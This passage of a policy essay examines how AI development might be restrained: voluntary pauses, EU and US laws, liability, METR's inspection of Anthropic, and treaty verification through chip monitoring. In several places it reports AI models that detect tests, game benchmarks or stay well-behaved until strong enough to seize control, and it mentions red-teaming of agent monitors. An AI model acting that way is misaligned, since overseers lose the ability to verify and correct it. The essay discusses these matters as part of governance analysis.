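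Anthropic can argue that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may build the dangerous system instead, and the world gains little. Withdrawing a promise in advance is also more honest than breaking it in an emergency. But the change shows that a voluntary rule offers limited protection. Competition is among the main reasons for wanting a rule, and this one now gives way when competition is closest. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

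Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he would require by law. He describes the company's measures as experiments and says that no incident prompted the delay.

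Both companies now say they need common rules. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers meet comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is infeasible and undesirable, but he does not think the public should have to trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

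### Why a halt may have to come early

Christiano worries about theft because a company that stops development must also be able to keep it stopped. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Christiano told Patel that superintelligence has perhaps a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development does not slow, so companies may have little time to improve their security.

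If a company halts work on a very powerful model because it sees signs of misalignment, and a foreign government then steals the weights, the company faces a rival with the same dangerous model and fewer precautions. Whether the company resumes work or watches the rival go ahead, the halt has failed when people most needed it.

The risk of theft grows with the length of the halt. If thieves have a 5% chance of succeeding in any month, a one-year halt has only a 54% chance of passing without a theft (0.95^12). Cutting the monthly chance to 1% would raise that to 89%, so better security gives alignment research more time. Christiano wants a pause in algorithmic work until companies have that security. A thief who broke in during an early pause would get something less dangerous than during a later one.

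His proposal amounts to a threshold for security instead of capability. This avoids some measurement problems, because a company would not have to show that its model was dangerous before it stopped. But it would have to stop while the evidence of danger was still weak and the commercial loss was certain, and it might have to wait a long time. Mowshowitz thinks it looks impossible to protect a model from a state while it runs in commercial data centres around the world, though a company might manage it for a model used only internally. Diario TI reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which shows both considerable effort and how much there was to fix.

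### Laws a company cannot waive

A law can remove the exception that Anthropic and OpenAI left themselves for when a rival catches up, because a company cannot repeal a law. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving a public body the power to stop a frontier model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

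Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to train or release a model, and the power to withdraw a model covers only the European market. A company could keep using the model in its own laboratories elsewhere, where most of the danger from automated AI research would arise.

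American states have concentrated on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Lawfare, the main duties in both laws apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, although some startups say they will still face compliance costs.

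Under SB 53, a developer that ignores its own published framework breaks the law. However, the developer can promise less in the first place, or rewrite the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so the state can enforce that framework but not the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company treats as its real policy.

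Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that transparency is no longer sufficient. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. No American law gives them this power yet. Congress has a 269-page draft bill, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* mentions it mainly for the dispute over preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals. A weak federal law that displaced the state laws would leave less protection than there is now.

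The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers a board committee, internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies. The accord may help establish what a responsible company does, and a future law could copy it. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a signatory that changed its mind would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

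### How large a penalty has to be

Even a binding law works only if companies expect to lose by breaking it. The economist Gary Becker made this the basis of a theory of punishment in 1968. If G is what a company gains from a breach, d is the probability that the authorities detect and punish it, and F is the penalty, the law deters a company that cares only about money when:

G < d × F

For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine of 3% under the EU's AI Act would be $1.5 billion. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine is $0.75 billion, and it would expect to profit from any breach worth more than that.

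A breach could easily be worth more than the expected fine. The company takes in about $5.8 billion in six weeks, so skipping a six-week delay would be profitable if it saved as little as 13% of that. Even if detection were certain, the fine would deter only gains below $1.5 billion, which is about 11 days of turnover. To deter a gain of $5 billion at 50% detection, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, or 20% of annual turnover. The maximum fine for a single violation under SB 53 is about 11 minutes of this company's turnover.

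Besides being fined, a developer that breaches the rules could lose its reputation, its best researchers or its government contracts. The power to withdraw a model may also deter it more than the fine, because withdrawal takes away the gain itself. But if the company believes the breach will let it reach superintelligence first, the gain, G, could exceed any fine it could pay. A legislature would then have to rely on physically preventing the breach, or on penalties for the individuals who ordered it.

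### Harms that leave nobody to sue

Unlike a fine, liability lets injured people sue the company that harmed them. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has reason to prevent it, even if no official tells it how. Amodei wants to keep this pressure on AI companies and does not think that obeying AI regulations should protect them from lawsuits.

Liability makes a developer careful about ordinary accidents but much less careful about disasters. It creates no incentive to prevent the worst harms, because if a superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no plaintiff, court or company left. The incentive is also weak for smaller catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5% of it, so its shareholders would have little financial reason to care whether the damage was $1 trillion or $20 trillion.

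In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed letting courts add punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a smaller harm that shows the developer was risking a catastrophe. The damages would be large enough to cover the catastrophe that might have happened, because a court could not award any after an extinction.

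Suppose a method of training agents has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, and the developer will never pay it. The same method has a one in ten chance each year of causing a $100 million hacking incident. If a court adds $100 billion in punitive damages for each such incident, the developer expects to pay an extra $10 billion a year. This equals the expected damage from the catastrophe, so the developer has the right financial incentive to find a safer method, even though no court will ever hear a case about the catastrophe.

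A company with a turnover of $50 billion could not pay $100 billion, so Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer with that much at stake would want to inspect developers closely and might refuse to cover a reckless one. Weil would hold developers strictly liable for such harms, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Amodei would hold them liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. The difference matters because nobody yet knows what reasonable care requires when training a superintelligence.

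American courts would struggle to do this without new legislation. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that such awards should seldom reach ten times the ordinary damages. In the example, the punitive damages are 1,000 times the ordinary damages. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and informed estimates differ enormously. If the court used one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the punitive damages would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion.

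The remedy also depends on near misses happening. It would suit an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but courts would have nothing to punish if a system behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to take control.

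## Inspection of AI companies by outsiders

Fines and stopping rules work only if outsiders can find out what happens inside a company. This is difficult in AI because the strongest models may stay inside a company for months before release. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An outsider who studied only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, as Mowshowitz concedes in the thezvi post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors). He argues that the unreleased models' scores rule out that conclusion.

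Companies publish their own risk reports, but these are an imperfect substitute for inspection. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall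 understates" the acceleration.

Inspectors need access, evidence and the competence to judge it if they are to correct a company's account. They must also be able to publish their findings, and somebody has to act on them. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the most thorough attempt at such an inspection so far.

### Getting in

Four METR researchers worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. As thezvi describes, Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, records of how much code its staff and agents produced, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

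Two Anthropic researchers also collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration, so refusing their help would have been foolish. But using their help meant that the inspectors relied partly on the company they were inspecting, and a company that wanted to mislead its inspectors could have chosen helpers who knew what to leave out.

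This access took time to build up. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company periodically and combine the results into a picture of the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR more direct access and editorial independence than in earlier assessments. METR says one of its employees also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The industry-wide plan matters because if regulators knew only that one company had doubled its speed, they could not tell whether it was pulling ahead of its competitors or keeping up with them.

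NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Unlike a financial auditor, who is paid by the client, METR therefore has no fee to lose by being critical. It could still lose its access, and an evaluator of frontier models can hardly work without that.

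So far METR has been willing to criticise. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, and to an argument that left out how much research might speed up before AI could fully automate it. To its credit, Anthropic let METR in again three months later. But this is one case, and the criticism did Anthropic little harm.

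### What METR found

Most METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, as quoted by thezvi, "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

News reports also give a narrower range, which belongs to a different estimate. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, its models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows only for statistical error in the measurement, while METR's wider range also allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

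The document released with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders could not have made that correction without access to the company.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. At that figure, a company working at twice its old pace would work at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI still contributes mostly by assisting human researchers, and METR saw only some signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

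Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes 12 times faster, the project becomes only about 1.8 times faster, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.85.

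The estimate could be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If a fair baseline were 25% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. But the estimate will soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

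The result is more credible because METR's own researchers had not expected it, so they were probably not just confirming what they already believed. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, predicting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. However, the evidence is strongest for the claim that progress has accelerated, weaker for any explanation of the cause, and weakest for the forecast. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

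### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose nothing about the redacted material except that Anthropic had removed it and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its main conclusions about risk. METR was free to publish the conclusions.

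Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement defending the decision by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He said that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might serve as a roadmap for other companies, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

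McCandlish has a point, because anyone who wants AI development to slow down should hesitate before publishing instructions for speeding it up. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers cannot tell how many of the cuts were made for safety and how many to protect the business.

The redactions are particularly harmful because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read the missing pages and reached a different conclusion, so even an honest summary is a poorer substitute for them than it would be for a simple measurement. According to thezvi, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders are least able to check the part of the assessment in which METR has least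 confidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can make the difficult judgments themselves and need to trust the evaluators only not to lie. Companies could then learn enough about each other's safety methods to copy them. Scientists who have nothing to gain from faster progress could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly one. METR admits that its assessment of Anthropic does not meet this standard, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than it should on such an important question.

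Outsiders could check the work in several ways without the company publishing instructions that others could follow. A second team could read the full report in confidence and publish only whether it agreed. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that is valuable today may be common knowledge in two years, but that would be too late for anyone deciding what to do now. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read everything, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. This would show the evidence to lawmakers, but few of them could interpret it without expert help.

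### Evaluators who stay

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's essay of September 12, proposed a more lasting arrangement in three steps: evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its staff and internal data. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

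Anthropic announced on October 15 that the first team had started. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. McCandlish says this is separate from the acceleration assessment, which began earlier. The terms are also better, since METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, states that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

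It is unclear whether these terms would have preserved the evidence that Anthropic cut in November. Much of it probably concerned training methods and computing power, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. The right to object in public is therefore important, because a company that applied a category too broadly would at least be embarrassed.

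METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News describes two lower tiers with less access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, while those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable finding from the bottom tier is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since Anthropic may have kept unfavourable ones from being published. OpenAI has also promised to bring in evaluators. They might find problems like those in the pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

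In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people are very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and wants their number to grow with the models' capabilities. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they inspect may also adopt that staff's assumptions, and rotation would help with this.

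Inspectors who hold company secrets are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, somebody stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill, and in May, attackers probed METR's infrastructure and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses and increased its spending on security. A nonprofit that inspected every leading company would hold secrets from all of them. Embedded evaluators can reduce this risk by reading sensitive files only on the company's own computers.

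### Government testers and proposals for audits

The UK founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Both test models by agreement with the developers, sometimes before release, and in late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their staff don't depend on donors, and they can draw on secret intelligence about how hostile states might use a model.

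Like METR, neither body had a legal right to enter a company when it began this work. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also prefer a tester that doesn't cause them trouble. A new administration can easily change such an office if no law establishes it. The US body was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it CAISI and changed its emphasis. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that Congress should formally authorise CAISI and might add a testing regime. Formal authorisation would make the office harder to abolish, but the office would need separate powers to demand access.

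*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes treating AI companies more like companies that publish financial accounts. Auditors with secure access to private information would check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with a standard. The proposal has four levels of assurance, from a short audit of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors. These levels would let readers distinguish a brief audit from a thorough one, which is difficult when every company describes its evaluators as independent. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would presumably rank well below the top level, because METR relied on Anthropic to supply honest data.

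Cotra thinks such plans are premature. An accountant can check a claim about revenue because people agree on what revenue is, but AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside teams to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the danger and looking for evidence. Her argument is convincing for questions such as whether a model would resist correction, but less so for plain facts about a company's safeguards, such as whether its monitor covers every agent or how many people can copy a model's weights. Auditors could start by checking those facts while researchers work out how to measure the rest.

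### When the company would rather not

A company that invites inspectors can also stop inviting them, and is most likely to do so when it has something to hide or a competitor is catching up. Access may therefore end just when the public needs it. For example, if inspectors with access would catch 80% of serious failures, but companies with such failures shut them out half the time, they would catch only 40%. A contract could help by setting in advance how long inspectors have access and letting them announce if it ends early. The announcement would warn the public of a possible problem, although the company might have ended access for a harmless reason.

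A law would be stronger. According to The Decoder, the law Amodei proposes would require qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If companies still chose their own testers, they could look for lenient ones. The agency enforcing the law could instead assign the testers and pay them from a levy on the whole industry.

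Inspectors also have to deal with models that can detect when they are being tested. Cotra adds that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can't tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can also read records of what agents did during ordinary work, ask what went into the training data, and check whether the company dropped a test that its model kept failing. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A repeatable test lets a second team check a result, but developers can also train their models to pass it, so evaluators need some secret tests that they replace often.

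### Who has to act on a finding

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) did not oblige anyone to act. It concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Cotra, going by METR's report and Anthropic's published policy, thinks the company has already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands. Anthropic, whose public report understated the acceleration, will also decide whether its own rules now apply.

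American bank examiners keep most of their findings secret, and depositors never see the rating that examiners give their bank. This secrecy does limited harm because the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR cannot give orders, so its influence depends on persuading the public, and redactions make that harder.

An inspector without the power to give orders can still be useful if somebody else has to respond to its recommendations. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can only make recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. For AI, 90 days may be too long, because a company moving at twice its old pace would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in six months.

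A stricter rule would set the consequence of a finding in advance. For example, if an outside inspector judged that a model had probably crossed a threshold, the developer would have to apply the stricter safeguards at once and keep them until it showed that the inspector was wrong. This would protect the public while the finding was in dispute, a period when a company now carries on as before. But it would also make each finding very expensive for the company, giving it much more reason to pressure whoever appoints and pays the inspector.

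## International agreements and how they would be checked

Neither an American nor a Chinese regulator could halt a training run in the other's country, so each government has a reason to go easy on its own companies. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

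### The race as a game

Suppose countries A and B each choose either to restrain AI development or to race. The first number in each cell is how much A values the result, and the second is how much B values it.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain AI development, because neither falls behind and both have more time to make AI safe. The worst result for either is to restrain development alone, since the rival gains the advantage and may still lose control of its own AI.

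A's best choice depends on t, the chance that B shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4t to A on average, while racing is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + t. Restraint is better only if t is above two thirds. Two governments that want restraint will therefore both race if each thinks the other is 60% likely to show it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this situation a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country prefers to race whatever the other does, because governments fear immediate defeat by a rival more than a later failure of alignment. Changing the 3s in the table to 5s would produce that result. Which model is right depends largely on what leaders believe. A leader who expects superintelligence to be safe sees much more to gain from building it first than one who thinks it would probably kill everyone.

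Inspection changes the numbers in either model. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability v, early enough for the other country to resume racing, so that each gets 2. A country that restrains then gets something even if its rival cheats, and its average result is 4t + 2v(1 − t). Racing is worth t(3 − v) + 2(1 − t), because a cheat who is caught gets 2 instead of 3. Restraint is the better choice when:

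t > 2(1 − v) / (3 − v)

If successful cheating is worth 5, the same steps give t > 2(1 − v) / (1 + v).

| Chance of catching a cheat in time (v) | Trust needed if cheating is worth 3 | Trust needed if cheating is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | No amount is enough |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 18% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

With good inspection, countries need almost the same level of trust under either model, so diplomats would not have to settle which one describes the race. But inspection alone cannot start cooperation, because a country that is certain its rival will race still does best by racing too.

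The calculation also assumes that a warning comes early enough to be useful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country has to respond. In its main example, a follower is six months behind the leader and at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It has less to copy as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped.

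Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so the follower could catch up faster if it began cheating later in the pause. If it began two years in, it would need 5.7 months. To deter cheating, the leader would have to monitor more closely as the pause went on, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it would make the agreement not worth signing.

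These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, because several inputs are other people's guesses. Gan also leaves out the harm a country might suffer from showing its secrets to inspectors. Still, the model gives a good reason to limit the supply of chips during a pause as well as their use.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

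Legislators have since taken up the idea. Andrea Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on September 8, 2026 that would prohibit superintelligence in the UK and require the government to promote an international ban. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with similar aims. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such laws, so his confidence about their momentum deserves some caution. He wants a coalition of strong countries to enforce an international ban without a global regulator.

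A country that bans superintelligence gives up little at first, because nobody has superintelligence yet. Under an enforceable treaty, countries would give up much more, because the limit on training would have to be well below any level that might be dangerous. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of such a treaty, which borrows from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

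Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a more detailed draft agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. A council led by the US and China would run the agreement, and its members could use sanctions, or stronger measures if those failed, against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

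The draft agreement's upper limit on training compute is lower than the amount used for several models that existed by 2025. For example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, and it might remain in force for decades.

This is a lot to ask of governments that disagree about the danger. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose losses on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They consider the plan worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is only 10%, but say that neither government yet has the political will.

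### Delay with an end date

*AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends delaying superintelligence instead of imposing an open-ended ban. The group is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. In its scenario, called Plan A, the US and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two countries take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that both can audit. They then raise a common ceiling on AI capability, and both advance at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems roughly equal to the best human experts and use those systems, under heavy guard, to solve alignment.

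The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Assuming that a rival hid the remaining 1.5% and used them as dangerously as it could, the project calculates that the rival would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (very rapid self-improvement by AI). The agreement's end date matters because of this delay, and also because treaties tend to collapse. Astral Codex Ten notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

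Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, so that neither country can hide a breakthrough. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the result as fundamentally an arms control deal. But published methods could help people outside the deal develop AI faster, a concern that also led Anthropic to redact METR's report. The plan tries to limit this risk by relying mostly on larger training runs for progress instead of better algorithms.

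Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that two governments can share a fear of uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead when the pause ends. Inspection could not resolve that disagreement. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

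*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, by a co-author of Plan A, concedes part of this. If China caught up, it would have much less reason to want a deal, although the US might want one more. Each country wants a deal most when it is behind, so the period when both would sign may be short or may never come.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario should have put serious domestic regulation before the deal with China, because a government that already restrains its own companies is more likely to get such a deal. Political demand for domestic rules also exists whatever China does.

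### An agency on the nuclear model

The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material into weapons. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority that would do similar work for AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting rules that the authority might later require, and individual countries could then make those rules law. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The authority would deal with existential risk and leave governments to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

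An AI agency with the powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could police most of the world, but not the US and China, the two countries that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including these two, and does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on its other members. The IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build a bomb. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the US and China each have a veto.

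The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are the better precedent because they let each side inspect the other directly. Under the New START treaty of 2010, each could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The MIRI draft follows this model more closely, since it lets the US and China check each other's compliance independently.

### Deterrence through sabotage

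Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that rivals might restrain each other without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power can sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, for example by hacking them, so neither can expect to get far ahead. They say this situation may soon exist between the major powers, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

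Deterrence requires very little trust, but it could easily start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, governments could be left with only the threat of missile strikes. It also argues that sabotage would probably only slow progress.

The nuclear comparison also fails on deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a nuclear power hesitates to strike first because its victim can retaliate, and hesitates more as the weapons become more destructive. But a country that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway doesn't reduce the danger by waiting, so in the paper's model the size of the possible disaster doesn't affect its decision to go ahead.

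The threat of sabotage could restore some of that hesitation, but only if governments acted before the rival finished training a superintelligence. They would have to decide from ambiguous intelligence whether a large data centre was training one or serving customers, and a mistake either way could be catastrophic.

Deterrence also does not make a completed system controllable. According to the US broadcaster VOA, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are.

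### Finding and watching the chips

All three kinds of agreement need a way to detect forbidden training. Most plans monitor chips, because a program is easy to copy and hide but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tracking chips as more reliable than tracking data centres, since developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

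New chips are the easiest to control. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of those chips. Only three companies make the memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a licensed data centre. If that failed, governments could stop production, and for now nobody could replace that production with a secret factory.

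Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can also monitor them by installing cameras, measuring data traffic, reading the chips' activity records, or rerunning part of a declared training job to see whether it produces the same result. Some of these methods still need development, but inspectors could cut the power to a site if they could not tell what its chips were doing.

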